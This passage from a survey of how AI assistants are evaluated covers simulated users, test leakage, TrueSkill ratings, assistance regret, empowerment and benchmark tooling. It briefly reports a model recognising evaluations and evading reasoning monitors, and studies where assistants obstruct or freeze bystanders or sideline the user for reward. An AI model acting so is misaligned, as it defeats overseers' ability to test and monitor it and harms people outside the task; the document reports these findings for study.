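The three larger models have almost the same efficiency scores, so these games may not distinguish strong assistants very well. Training helped the small model a lot, but the test closely resembled the training. Both used the same Overcooked kitchens, and the household training partners were slightly altered versions of the test partners. DeepSeek-V3.1 also played every partner and graded every assistant's manner, so an assistant that happens to suit that model has an advantage in both the games and the grading.

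### Whether simulated users behave like people

Barres and colleagues checked their simulated user by sampling conversations and having two people mark the simulated user's errors in each one. An error is critical if it makes the task impossible, as when the simulated user asks for something that contradicts its own goal.

| Setting | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
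| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

These errors make scores harder to interpret. With critical errors in 13% of airline conversations, even a perfect assistant would have a pass^1 of about 87%. If the errors occurred at random, its pass^4 would be about 57%. A better language model in the user's role would raise these limits, but the final score doesn't distinguish an assistant's unreliability from its simulated customer's. The tasks also contained mistakes. According to its *τ³-Bench* announcement, Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions in all three original settings, many of them after outside audits.

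The simulated phone customers make fewer errors because the phone limits what they can say and do. But the reviewers mainly checked whether these customers followed their instructions, rather than whether they behaved like real ones. A real person with a broken phone may press buttons before anyone tells them to, misread the screen or hang up. The standing rules forbid most of this, so the restrictions that make the simulated customers reliable also make them less realistic.

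Small changes to the simulated user can noticeably affect scores. Barres and colleagues described some simulated phone customers as a 41-year-old office administrator and others as an anxious 64-year-old retired librarian. As expected, assistants did better with the administrator. With customers who had no character description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Sierra later had simulated customers call three voice assistants. The assistants completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clean audio and polite turn-taking, but only 26 to 38% when callers interrupted and had accents, background noise and bad connections. Voice assistants have since improved quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* page lists the best at 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text.

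None of this shows how a simulated user compares with a real one. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI agents with 290 people and with simulated people played by GPT-4o. The paper reports 2,000 simulated conversations, but the design it describes gives 1,000. In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and a starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI has a reason to hide something, such as the fact that a product doesn't suit the buyer. The researchers varied five traits of the AI, including warmth and transparency. A transparent AI showed the other party some of its private reasoning.

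Results with simulated and real buyers differed most in the sales scenario. A language model scored the AI's truthfulness, how much the buyer learned and the buyer's financial benefit. Transparency lowered all three scores with simulated buyers but raised them with real ones, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have concluded that hiding the reasoning was better for customers. Contrary to the language model's scores, however, the real buyers rated the transparent AI as less truthful, perhaps because they could read its motives.

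In the salary negotiations with simulated candidates, the candidates' personalities mattered most. Agreeable candidates, for instance, won fewer points. With real candidates, the AI's traits had larger effects than the candidates' personalities, and transparency had the largest. This fits an earlier replication of 156 psychology experiments, cited by Cohen and colleagues, in which language models reproduced most of the main effects but made them two to three times as large as in people. A model told to be agreeable probably behaves more agreeably than an agreeable person does.

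The personality comparison also has a simpler explanation: 265 of the 290 participants scored high on agreeableness, which left little variation to measure. This can't explain the reversal on transparency, because the researchers assigned the level of transparency themselves. But each scenario had only 58 participants, or about a dozen per version of the AI, and the statistical method doesn't test whether an effect could be due to chance. In a third kind of scenario, where a health official's AI might play down travel restrictions, the simulated results mostly matched the real ones. I would therefore treat the reversal as a warning about simulated users in general, but as weak evidence about transparency.

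*CollabBench* offers a more encouraging result, because its simulation showed the same pattern as a study with real people. Fifteen participants played the household game with three versions of the small Qwen model: the original, one trained only to finish quickly, and one trained to be considerate as well. Both trained versions finished faster than the original, and people found the speed-only version efficient but cold. However, the participants were mostly men and averaged about 22 years old, and the three versions differed a great deal. The study supports using simulated partners to detect large differences when both players want the same thing, but it doesn't show whether the 15 simulated personalities resemble real people.

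He and colleagues rely on earlier checks of the simulated people in *PACT*. The intentions of a simulated person with a matching profile scored 0.81 for similarity in meaning to a real person's, compared with 0.55 for a generic simulation. Participants also recognised the same simulated person across different behaviours 76% of the time. That is decent evidence that the routines are lifelike, but the experiment depends on how people answer questions, which these checks don't cover.

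The puzzle study suggests that simulated users may also miss how people adapt to an AI partner. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by internal numbers, and some people began to do the same, typing commands such as "put ID0 on 0,0". A designer who built a simulated Helper from research on human pairs would have made it ask more questions when it couldn't see the board, but the real participants and the AI did less to clear up misunderstandings.

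### Leaked tasks and recognised tests

A high score can also mean that the assistant has seen the answers. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard withdrew one agent's results because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test. That leak was easy to remove, but a leak into a model's training data is much harder to find, as the dispute over Qwen and MATH-500 showed.

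Conversation only partly protects a test against memorization. The simulated user's wording changes from run to run, but the correct final state of the database doesn't, so a model that remembers it can succeed without asking the user questions. The phone tasks are better protected because over 2,000 combinations of faults remain unused, although they involve the same few repairs. Developers can also keep the tasks secret, as in the office automation test that Artificial Analysis added to its index in September 2026.

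A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with a customer. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, where researchers would look for such signs.

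The card's finding alone doesn't show that recognising a test inflates customer-service scores, but τ²-bench would be easy to recognise as a test. Its simulated customer John Smith lives at 123 Main Street, Anytown, has a phone number beginning with 555, and will do only one thing at a time. Researchers could run the same tasks with believable customers and compare the scores, but a model that recognises both versions as tests would show no difference.

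## How to score help

When no program can score a result, as with the waterfalls that agents build in BASALT, people have to judge it and researchers have to turn their judgments into numbers. Researchers usually show a judge two attempts and ask which is better, so that judges don't have to agree on what a seven out of ten means.

### Turning comparisons into ratings

BASALT's organisers used TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft Research built to match players on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel present it in *TrueSkill* as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. For each player, it stores an estimate of skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. A new player starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of about 8.3. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from match to match around their true skill, with a standard deviation, β, of about 4.17 by default. The player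 who performs better wins, unless the two performances are close enough for a draw.

If we ignore draws, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose A has a rating of 27 and B a rating of 25, each with an uncertainty of 0.7, which was typical in the 2021 contest. The denominator is √(34.72 + 0.98), or about 5.98, so the probability is Φ(2 / 5.98), or about 0.63.

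A's two-point lead has an uncertainty of only about 1 point, so we can be about 98% sure that A is the better agent. But A will still lose more than a third of its matches, because performance varies so much from one attempt to the next.

Each result changes both ratings. *TrueSkill* (Heungsub Lee, 2018), the documentation for a Python version of the system, gives an example in which one new player beats another. The winner rises to 29.4, the loser falls to 20.6, and both uncertainties shrink to 7.2. If they draw, both stay at 25 but the uncertainties shrink further, to 6.5. The software sets the probability of a draw at only 10%, so a draw counts as strong evidence that the players are equally good. That makes sense when two people play a close game, but less sense when a judge calls a draw because both agents wandered about and did nothing recognisable.

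### Draws and normalisation in BASALT

In 2021, judges called 80% of BASALT comparisons a draw. If we set TrueSkill's draw probability to 80%, the match between A and B above ends in a draw 77% of the time, while A wins 18% and B about 5%. Most judgments then give little information about which agent is better, which helps explain why the organisers needed thousands of them.

The draw rate in 2022 was between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. The organisers had replaced a small pool of contractors with 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and give a reason for every choice. The organisers threw out 417 poor answers and kept 3,049. Milani and colleagues warn that the new raters may account for the lower draw rate. But the agents had also improved, and some comparisons now included expert humans or an agent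 acting at random, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. Asking both groups of raters to judge the same videos would have shown how much the change of raters affected the draw rate.

Ratings from the two years can't be compared because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 10 to every rating would leave every predicted result the same. In 2022, the humans and the random agent at least gave readers fixed points for comparison.

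To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each rating x to

(x − mean) / max(σ, 1),

where the mean and σ are now those of all the agents' ratings on that task. Dividing by σ alone would give every task the same spread, even one where the agents were practically identical. Shah and colleagues set a minimum of 1 so that tiny differences would not turn into large ones.

The minimum changed who won the 2021 contest. The scores for building a house had a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so without the minimum the best house score would have grown from 0.18 to about 2. Recalculated from the published scores without the minimum, the averages are 1.28 for obsidian, 0.85 for NotYourRL, 0.65 for mina and 0.48 for KAIROS, the actual winner. The organisers were right not to let the house scores decide the result, since the differences between those scores were much smaller than their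 typical uncertainty of 0.7.

However, the minimum also gives more weight to tasks where scores vary widely, and KAIROS did best on the task with the widest spread. If we leave the house scores alone but rescale the other three tasks to match their spread, KAIROS still drops to third. A close contest like this one has no clear overall winner, and the scores for each task are more informative than the average.

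### What the assistant contributed

BASALT's agents worked alone, so the result was all theirs. When a person and an assistant work together, we also need to know what the assistant added. In the building game, Laidlaw and colleagues measured this by the share of the house completed, the number of place and break actions the human took, the share the assistant built, and people's ratings.

Any one of these measures can favour the wrong assistant. Suppose a house needs 100 blocks and a person working alone has just enough time to place them all. The table compares four invented assistants.

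| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Correct blocks placed by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Places 30 blocks correctly | 100% | 70 | 30 |
| Places 50 correctly and 25 wrongly | 100% | 75 | 50 |
| Shuts the person out and places 40 correctly | 40% | 0 | 40 |

Most people would want the second assistant, but no column puts it alone in first place. Its completion score is the same as that of an assistant that does nothing. The assistant that shuts the person out does best on the number of human actions, and the careless one, whose mistakes the person has to clear up, does best on the number of correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract wrong blocks from the assistant's share, which reduces the careless assistant's score from 50 to 25, but then the assistant that shuts the person out comes first, with 40.

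Counting actions works best when the same amount of work gets done with and without help. In the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues divided the number of actions each participant took with an assistant by the number they took alone, so that slow and fast builders could count equally. But the count includes only placing and breaking blocks, so it doesn't measure the time and patience a person loses when an assistant keeps standing in the doorway.

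Ratings can pick up that sort of annoyance, but a person may not notice a mistake, or may like a friendly assistant that did very little. In the sales experiment described earlier, real buyers learned more from the AI that showed its reasoning, yet rated it as less truthful. Ratings and measured benefits measure different things, so a study should report both.

### Why the assistant shouldn't be paid only for its own work

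A small calculation shows why Laidlaw and colleagues warn against rewarding an assistant only for its own actions. Suppose ten blocks remain, each worth 1 point, and each player can place one block per step. The discount factor is 0.95, as in the building game, and the assistant can obstruct the human without penalty.

| What the assistant does | Reward for both players' blocks | Reward for the assistant's blocks only |
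|---|---|---|
| Works beside the human for 5 steps | 9.05 | 4.52 |
| Blocks the human and works alone for 10 steps | 8.03 | 8.03 |

With a shared reward, the assistant does better by letting the human work, because the house is finished sooner. If the assistant is rewarded only for its own blocks, it gains by taking the human's, even though the job then takes twice as long. A researcher who trains several assistants and keeps the one that did the largest share of the work risks favoring the same behavior.

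### Assistance regret

A raw score also doesn't show how much better the pair could have done. Assistance regret, the shortfall from the best possible pair of policies, does. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the human's preference in round t is θ_t, and the α-assistance regret over T rounds is

R = α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r(what the pair actually did; θ_t).

The maximum is over all fixed pairs of policies, chosen with hindsight, and r is the reward for one round. If α is 1, the regret is the whole shortfall from the best pair.

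Suppose the best pair would have earned 800 points over 1,000 rounds and the actual pair earned 500. The full regret is 300. The guarantee mentioned earlier, about 63% of the best pair's reward, corresponds to α = 1 − 1/e. Using that α lowers the target to about 506 and the regret to about 6. Two players can therefore have almost no regret by this measure and still miss more than a third of the available reward.

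At that α, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' two learning algorithms, one for each player, have regret that grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). The average regret per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about a 16-fold increase in rounds. If the players start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, regret grows no faster than roughly √T, and halving the average takes about a fourfold increase in rounds.

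The human's algorithm computes the plan that a single planner controlling both players would follow, then plays the human's part of it. The proof relies on this plan rarely changing, so that the assistant has time to catch up. Real people don't follow such an algorithm. The proof also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover people whose preferences change because of what the assistant does.

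Assistance regret is a sensible way to score a human-assistant pair, but it can be unfair to the assistant. If the human gives poor clues, regret will be high even when the assistant makes the best possible use of them. To compare assistants paired with the same human model, it is fairer to measure how far each falls short of the best assistant for that human. Nobody can calculate either measure in a game as large as the building game, so researchers have to compare against a substitute, such as an assistant that can see the goal.

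### Help that the person didn't need

People often want to do things for themselves, but all the measures so far assume that more help is better, as long as it is correct. *Smart Help*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, presents a household test built around this problem. A simulated person tries to make coffee, make breakfast or tidy a room, but has limited abilities and may, for example, be unable to lift a heavy object or open a microwave. A robot helper has to infer both what the person is trying to do and which steps they can't manage.

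During training, the robot earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if the person could have done it alone, so unneeded help loses it 10 points overall. Cao and colleagues then score the robot on six measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of tasks finished |
| Goal success rate | Average share of a task's goals completed by either player |
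| Helping necessity | Share of the robot's completed goals that the person could not have managed, with unfinished tasks counting as 0 |
| Helping rate | How often the robot helps when the person needs it |
| Episode length | Average number of steps, up to 30 |
| Success weighted by path length | Average of d / max(d, l) for finished tasks and 0 for unfinished ones, where d is the fewest steps possible and l the number taken |

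In one example, the person can't open the microwave but can switch it off. A robot that does both scores 0.5 on helping necessity, while one that only opens the door scores 1. Both robots have the same ordinary success rate.

The penalty made the robot slightly more selective. Without it, the robot had a success rate of 0.488 and a helping necessity of 0.455. When Cao and colleagues added the penalty late in training, the success rate was 0.483 and helping necessity rose to 0.498. But in a shorter training run, using the penalty from the beginning cut the success rate from 0.419 to 0.181, probably because a robot that hasn't yet learned to help mostly learns that helping is risky.

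The published values of helping necessity can't all be right. Under the printed formula, each task contributes at most 1 if it is finished and 0 if it isn't, so helping necessity can't exceed the success rate. Yet the published value is higher than the success rate for several helpers, including the final one (0.498 against 0.483). Cao and colleagues may have calculated it without setting unfinished tasks to 0. The comparison between helpers may still hold, but another researcher who follows the formula will get different numbers.

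The test also leaves out cases where the robot should do nothing, because Cao and colleagues removed seven combinations of task and ability in which the person could finish alone. The robot judges whether people need help by what they are able to do, but someone who can carry a heavy pan may still be glad if somebody else does it.

### When to stay silent

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) includes episodes in which the robot should never step in. In one of its examples, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should not step in while his mistake makes no difference, but it should fetch the apple from the refrigerator once he has looked for it without finding it.

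The precise intervention rate is the share of episodes needing help in which the robot acts at the right time. The precise silence rate is the share of the other episodes in which it stays silent throughout. The main score is the average of the two.

| Model | Intervention rate | Silence rate | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneThinker | 0.00% | 100.00% | 50.00 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 43.31 | 2.25% |
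| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 55.05 | 3.80% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 67.81 | 14.36% |

OneThinker never intervened in any episode and scored 50. A robot that always intervened would also score 50, since it would catch every case that needed help and fail every other one. So 50 is the baseline for this scale. GPT-5.4 scores only 5 points above it, and Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, scores about 18 points above it. (Their abstract gives MindClaw's intervention rate as 36.63%, which doesn't match the table.) A system that never intervened would look excellent if a benchmark reported only the silence rate, or if it reported overall accuracy and most of its episodes needed no help.

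Still, equal weights may not suit a real home. Suppose only one episode in 100 needs help. A robot that always helps when needed and stays silent in 90% of the other episodes has an average score of 95. But it interrupts needlessly about ten times for every time it is useful, and some people would switch it off for that.

The rule about timing is debatable too. *MindHelper* counts help as premature until the false belief gets in the way, but a considerate housemate might tell David about the apple before the search starts. Good timing also doesn't guarantee useful help, as MindClaw's low completion rate shows.

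### Giving the person more control

Some assistants try to increase the person's empowerment instead of inferring the goal, like the coding assistants mentioned earlier. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define empowerment for a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s).

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state it leads to after T steps, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing the actions tells us about the outcome. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and someone who can't change anything has 0.

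Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors. The robot should open doors that lead somewhere new, because opening a door that is too small for the person, or a second door to the same room, adds nothing.

A test of the idea used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and a helper can move the blocks. One kind of helper inferred the person's goal from their movements, and another maximised empowerment without considering the goal. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps.

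| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two options, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two options, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

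Inferring the goal works best when the helper's list of possible goals is short and correct. With a long or wrong list, the helper sometimes puts a block on top of the real goal. The person then waits beside it, which gives the helper no new evidence, so both stay stuck. A helper that maximises the person's empowerment would move the block because it limits their options.

The step counts understate how many steps goal inference takes because they leave out failed trials. In the centre, the helper that considers every cell averages 2.27 steps, less than half as many as the empowerment helper, but this excludes the half of its trials that reached the 1,000-step limit. Including them would raise its average to about 501.

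Du and colleagues also tried this approach with people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with awkward thrusters. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute there, so they roughly approximated it by measuring how widely the final states varied across simulated sequences of actions. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often.

Empowerment can be a misleading measure of help, though, because opening a door to a room the person hates raises the score as much as opening one to a room they love. It is more useful for checking that an assistant hasn't reduced someone's options than for measuring whether they got what they wanted.

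### People the score leaves out

In an assistance game, harm to a third person counts only if the human's reward function includes it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to a bystander the assistant has no reason to consider.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a series of goals. Some assistants learned to increase the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment beside each trained assistant with its empowerment beside one that acted at random. By their definition, a trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than the random one does. The table shows how often this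 happened, with 100 grids in each row.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants hindered the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander moved near the user.

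More power didn't always make things worse. The assistant that increased the user's empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random, so it already allowed for those movements and had less reason to prevent them. The assistant that inferred the user's goal may have treated the movements as a nuisance, which would explain the 96%.

Comparing against a random assistant makes some of these results look worse than they are. A random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander in the corner counts as harmful, even though the bystander would be no better off without it. Comparing against no assistant would separate causing harm from failing to help. The definition also counts any loss as harm, however small. Unless researchers filter out small differences, noise alone could produce a rate near 50% for an assistant that has no real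 effect, though the 96% result is much harder to explain that way.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 grids in which the user-only version had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Equal weights were a convenient choice, and the experiment doesn't establish how much of the user's success should be given up for the bystander's freedom. A benchmark can report the two people's results separately so that readers can decide this for themselves.

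## Whether shared benchmarks speed up evaluation

Researchers who reuse an existing testbed avoid most of the work of setting one up. Laidlaw and colleagues had to write a simulator, record people building houses and train eight human models before they could compare assistants in MBAG. BASALT's organisers had to find dozens of judges.

Shared benchmarks can save time in four ways. Small diagnostic environments let researchers find faults before starting a long experiment, and fast simulators shorten training. Reusing stored human judgments reduces the number of new ones researchers have to collect. Ready-made software makes studies with people easier to run.

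### Small worlds that test one thing

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built ten small environments for testing algorithms that learn from demonstrations or comparisons. They compare these environments to unit tests, which programmers use to check one piece of code at a time. The design followed three rules. Each environment should test a single ability or known fault, so that a failure points to its cause (isolation). It should be as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly and researchers can repeat it enough times to average out luck (parsimony). The environments together should cover many abilities, because passing one narrow test shows little about an algorithm (coverage).

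In RiskyPath, the agent can walk to the goal in two steps or take a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and to a trap the other half. Each step at the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in the trap gives −100. The shortcut's expected reward is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5 for every step that follows, while the safe route always reaches the goal, one step later than a successful shortcut.

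RiskyPath reveals a fault in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that many current algorithms build on. The method assumes that a demonstrator follows a path τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the path's total reward. A lucky shortcut arrives one step earlier than the safe route and earns 1 more, so the method treats it as e, or about 2.7, times as likely, even though the demonstrator can't choose to be lucky. As expected, the method did badly, and a later version that handles chance events correctly did well.

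The two EarlyTerm worlds test for termination bias, the tendency to prolong or cut short an episode regardless of the feedback. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or end the episode by moving to a third. Each step gives a reward of 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop as soon as it can. An agent that always prolongs the episode will get a perfect score in EarlyTerm+ and a terrible one in EarlyTerm−.

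Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL, the adversarial imitation method described earlier, 15 times each. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play in EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. Two of the researchers had helped write one of the implementations that failed in EarlyTerm−. Someone who compared the three only on Hopper, where staying upright earns points, would probably have misjudged which was best.

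Other environments show when a kind of feedback can't work at all. In InitShift, the expert starts at the root of a small tree and walks to the best leaf, but the learner starts on a different branch. The expert's demonstrations contain nothing about that branch, so algorithms that rely on them fail. Some do worse than random play because the learner needs to turn the opposite way from the expert. An algorithm that compares clips of the learner's own attempts solves the task easily.

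### Repairing a preference learner

The suite also helped Freire and colleagues improve a program that learns a reward from comparisons between clips. The program's results varied widely from run to run. In a world called Branching, the agent earns nothing until it chooses correctly between two options ten times in a row, which random play manages once in 1,024 attempts. The program scored lower there than algorithms that could copy the route from a demonstration.

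Another clue came from a grid in which the agent sees its position and a list of irrelevant random numbers. On average, the program did better with 50 random numbers than with 5, although more noise should make the task harder.

The researchers suspected that the clips were too similar. The clips come from the agent's own behaviour, and the agent goes wherever the learned reward is currently highest. If it reaches an excellent state that no clip has shown, the learned reward there is arbitrary, and probably lower than the reward for a decent state that the comparisons have covered. The agent therefore learns to avoid the excellent state, so later clips never show it and the mistake persists. Random noise had helped by making the agent explore more states.

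They tried three changes. Training the policy more slowly helped a little in Branching. Giving the agent a bonus for visiting situations that appeared in few clips also helped there, but the agent did badly in two worlds with many possible states, probably because it explored too much. The simplest change, having the agent take a random action 10% of the time while recording clips, worked best. Its results were as good as before or much better in every world.

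This shows convincingly how small worlds help with debugging. A single large environment would have shown only whether the bonus raised or lowered the score, not whether the program was exploring better or too much. However, Freire and colleagues didn't measure how much time the suite saved or report testing the improved program on a realistic task. None of their worlds contains a second player, so an assistant could pass all ten without being able to help anyone. The variants of the two-goal game described earlier would be a natural start for a similar suite about assistance.

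### Simulators that run on graphics cards

Assistive Gym (Erickson and colleagues, 2020) simulates a robot that helps a person with limited mobility, for instance by washing or feeding them. Its successor, *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026), runs on a graphics card and can run over a thousand copies of the simulation at once. Its robot arm scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds the person, washes their arm while they are in bed, or lifts their weak arm into place.

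The table gives the number of simulated steps per second for the four tasks that Hinckeldey and colleagues compared.

| Task | Assistax | Assistive Gym | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 31,698 | 228 | 139 |
| Bathing in bed | 39,945 | 97 | 412 |
| Lifting an arm | 39,154 | 140 | 280 |
| Feeding | 39,028 | 171 | 228 |

The 412-fold speedup overstates Assistax's advantage because it compares 1,024 copies on an expensive graphics card with a single copy on a 64-core server processor. If Assistive Gym ran a copy on every core at the same speed, the ratio would fall to about 6. The 412-fold figure also covers only simulation, not learning. A full training run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes in Assistax and about 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym with several processes, so training is roughly 25 times as fast in Assistax. Hinckeldey and colleagues call this comparison only indicative,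 since the two set-ups also use different training software.

A 25-fold speedup still changes what a small laboratory can do. For each algorithm on each task, the researchers tried 168 combinations of settings with 12 runs per combination, or 2,016 runs. If each were a full training run, running them one after another would take 28 days at 20 minutes per run and almost two years at 8.3 hours per run.

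Assistax gets some of its speed from simplifying the physics. It uses rigid shapes such as boxes and capsules, and it ignores collisions that are unlikely to matter. Simulating cloth would slow it down a great deal, so it has no equivalent of Assistive Gym's dressing task.

### Unfamiliar partners with visible preferences

The simulated human in Assistax can move an arm or the head, depending on the task, and may have a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of movement. It trains with a robot by reinforcement learning, and both receive the same reward. Part of this reward depends on the human's preferences for how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves, and whether it keeps contact or pokes repeatedly. After training, the researchers discard the robot and fix the human's policy. They made 630 of these simulated humans for each task and published them for others to use.

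Hinckeldey and colleagues tested cooperation with strangers by training new robots with five of these humans and then pairing the robots with the other 625. They deliberately made the test hard by choosing the five who cared most about speed. The robots scored clearly lower with the unfamiliar humans. Almost all of the gap came from the part of the reward that depends on preferences, so the robots could still do the task but did it in a way the new humans disliked. The gap was much smaller when the robots trained with more partners or with randomly selected ones.

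The robot in this test doesn't have to learn what the human wants, because at every step it receives seven numbers that describe the human's preferences. It fails because it hasn't learned how to act on unfamiliar numbers, which is a real problem but a different problem from learning preferences. One version of the two-goal game also shows the robot the goal.

Hiding the seven numbers from the robot might not be enough. The published simulated humans learned alongside robots that could already read their preferences, so training gave them no incentive to reveal those preferences. They would need retraining with robots that can't see the numbers. They also learned without any recordings of people. In MBAG, the human models trained without recordings predicted real people worst and produced the worst assistants. Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated humans don't capture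 the full complexity of human behaviour.

Assistax is therefore good evidence that a shared simulator can speed up training, but little evidence about which methods would help a person whose wishes the robot doesn't know.

### Reusing human judgments

A faster simulator does little to speed up evaluation in BASALT, because people have to watch the videos. Milani and colleagues published the judgments from the 2022 contest in the BEDD dataset, along with the videos and the software used to collect the judgments. The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or a little over five minutes each, and cost $14,849. They cover 17 agents: those from the 13 best teams, the baseline, the random agent and the two human experts.

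Researchers can add a new agent to this ranking without repeating the old comparisons. Each of the 17 agents appears in an average of about 359 of the 3,049 comparisons (2 × 3,049 / 17). At the same speed and price, that many comparisons for a new agent would take about 32 hours and cost about $1,750, roughly 12% of the original effort. Fewer might be enough, because the software picks the pairs that should most reduce the uncertainty of the TrueSkill ratings.

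People still have to judge every comparison that includes the new agent. That agent must attempt the tasks in the same Minecraft worlds as the stored agents, so that judges see both players start from the same place. The judges will also be new and may have different standards from the workers of 2022. A researcher could check this by mixing some of the old pairs into the new batch and seeing whether the new judges give the same answers as the old ones.

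Milani and colleagues suggest also checking the judges' answers to detailed questions about each pair. The random agent should do badly on every question except the one about harm to the village, since an agent that does almost nothing rarely damages anything. If it does well on the other questions, the judges probably aren't paying attention.

The stored judgments could also train a program to predict which video people would prefer. Milani and colleagues propose using this program for quick feedback during development, with people making the final decision. That seems right, because an agent that trains against an automatic judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Milani and colleagues give a similar warning about simpler measures, such as counting clicks to estimate how many blocks an agent has placed.

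Shared data can also pass its mistakes on to everyone who uses it. BEDD includes 361 hours of demonstrations, and in 67 recordings of the cave task, one player finds a cave, carries on exploring and then leaves to look for other caves. An algorithm that copies these recordings will learn not to stop. The researchers list the faulty recordings they found so that other groups can remove them without having to find them again.

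So far, the saving exists mostly on paper, since no later agent appears to have joined the human ranking.

### Software for studies with people

To test an agent with real people, researchers need a web page, a waiting room, a way to pair up players and a system for saving the data. They often rebuild all this for every study. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents two tools meant to replace this custom work.

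CoGrid is a library for building multiplayer grid worlds. The same code can run in a fast mode for training or a slow mode that works in a web browser. In Overcooked, the fast mode reaches 5.6 million steps per second with 1,024 copies on one graphics card, compared with about 3,400 for the original game. The slow mode runs at about 450 steps per second, which is enough for one person playing in real time.

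The Multi-User Gymnasium turns such an environment into an online experiment, with instructions, surveys and payment codes. It can run the game in each participant's browser, so that a slow connection doesn't delay every key press. When two people play together, each browser predicts the other player's next action, usually as a repeat of their last one. If the prediction is wrong, the browser goes back to the last confirmed state and quickly replays the steps with the correct action.

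McDonald and Gonzalez tried the tools with people playing Overcooked for 20 rounds, either with each other or with an agent trained in self-play. After exclusions, 23 people had played with the agent and 36 with another person. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per round. Pairs of one person and one agent delivered far fewer and didn't improve, while pairs of people improved steadily. The people who played with the agent did change their behaviour, delivering a growing share of the dishes themselves while the total stayed the same. A single final score would not have shown this change, and it would not have occurred in tests that used only a fixed human model.

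The 69 people recruited for Overcooked each earned at most $3 for about 15 minutes, so paying them cost no more than $207 before fees. For a study this small, programming the experiment could easily cost more than that, which is the best argument for sharing the software.

But these studies don't show how much time the tools save. McDonald and Gonzalez didn't compare the effort of using them with that of building a custom experiment. They also ran the games on a server instead of in the participants' browsers, and trained the Overcooked agent in CoGrid's slow mode, so the experiments with people used neither of the main speed advantages. A second study, with a volleyball game, showed that the software works with games from other libraries. But it has no chat, so researchers can't yet use it to test an assistant that asks questions.

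### The argument from speech recognition

All of these tools can save individual researchers some work. A larger claim is that a field progresses faster when everyone works on the same test, and the best-known support for it comes from speech and language research.

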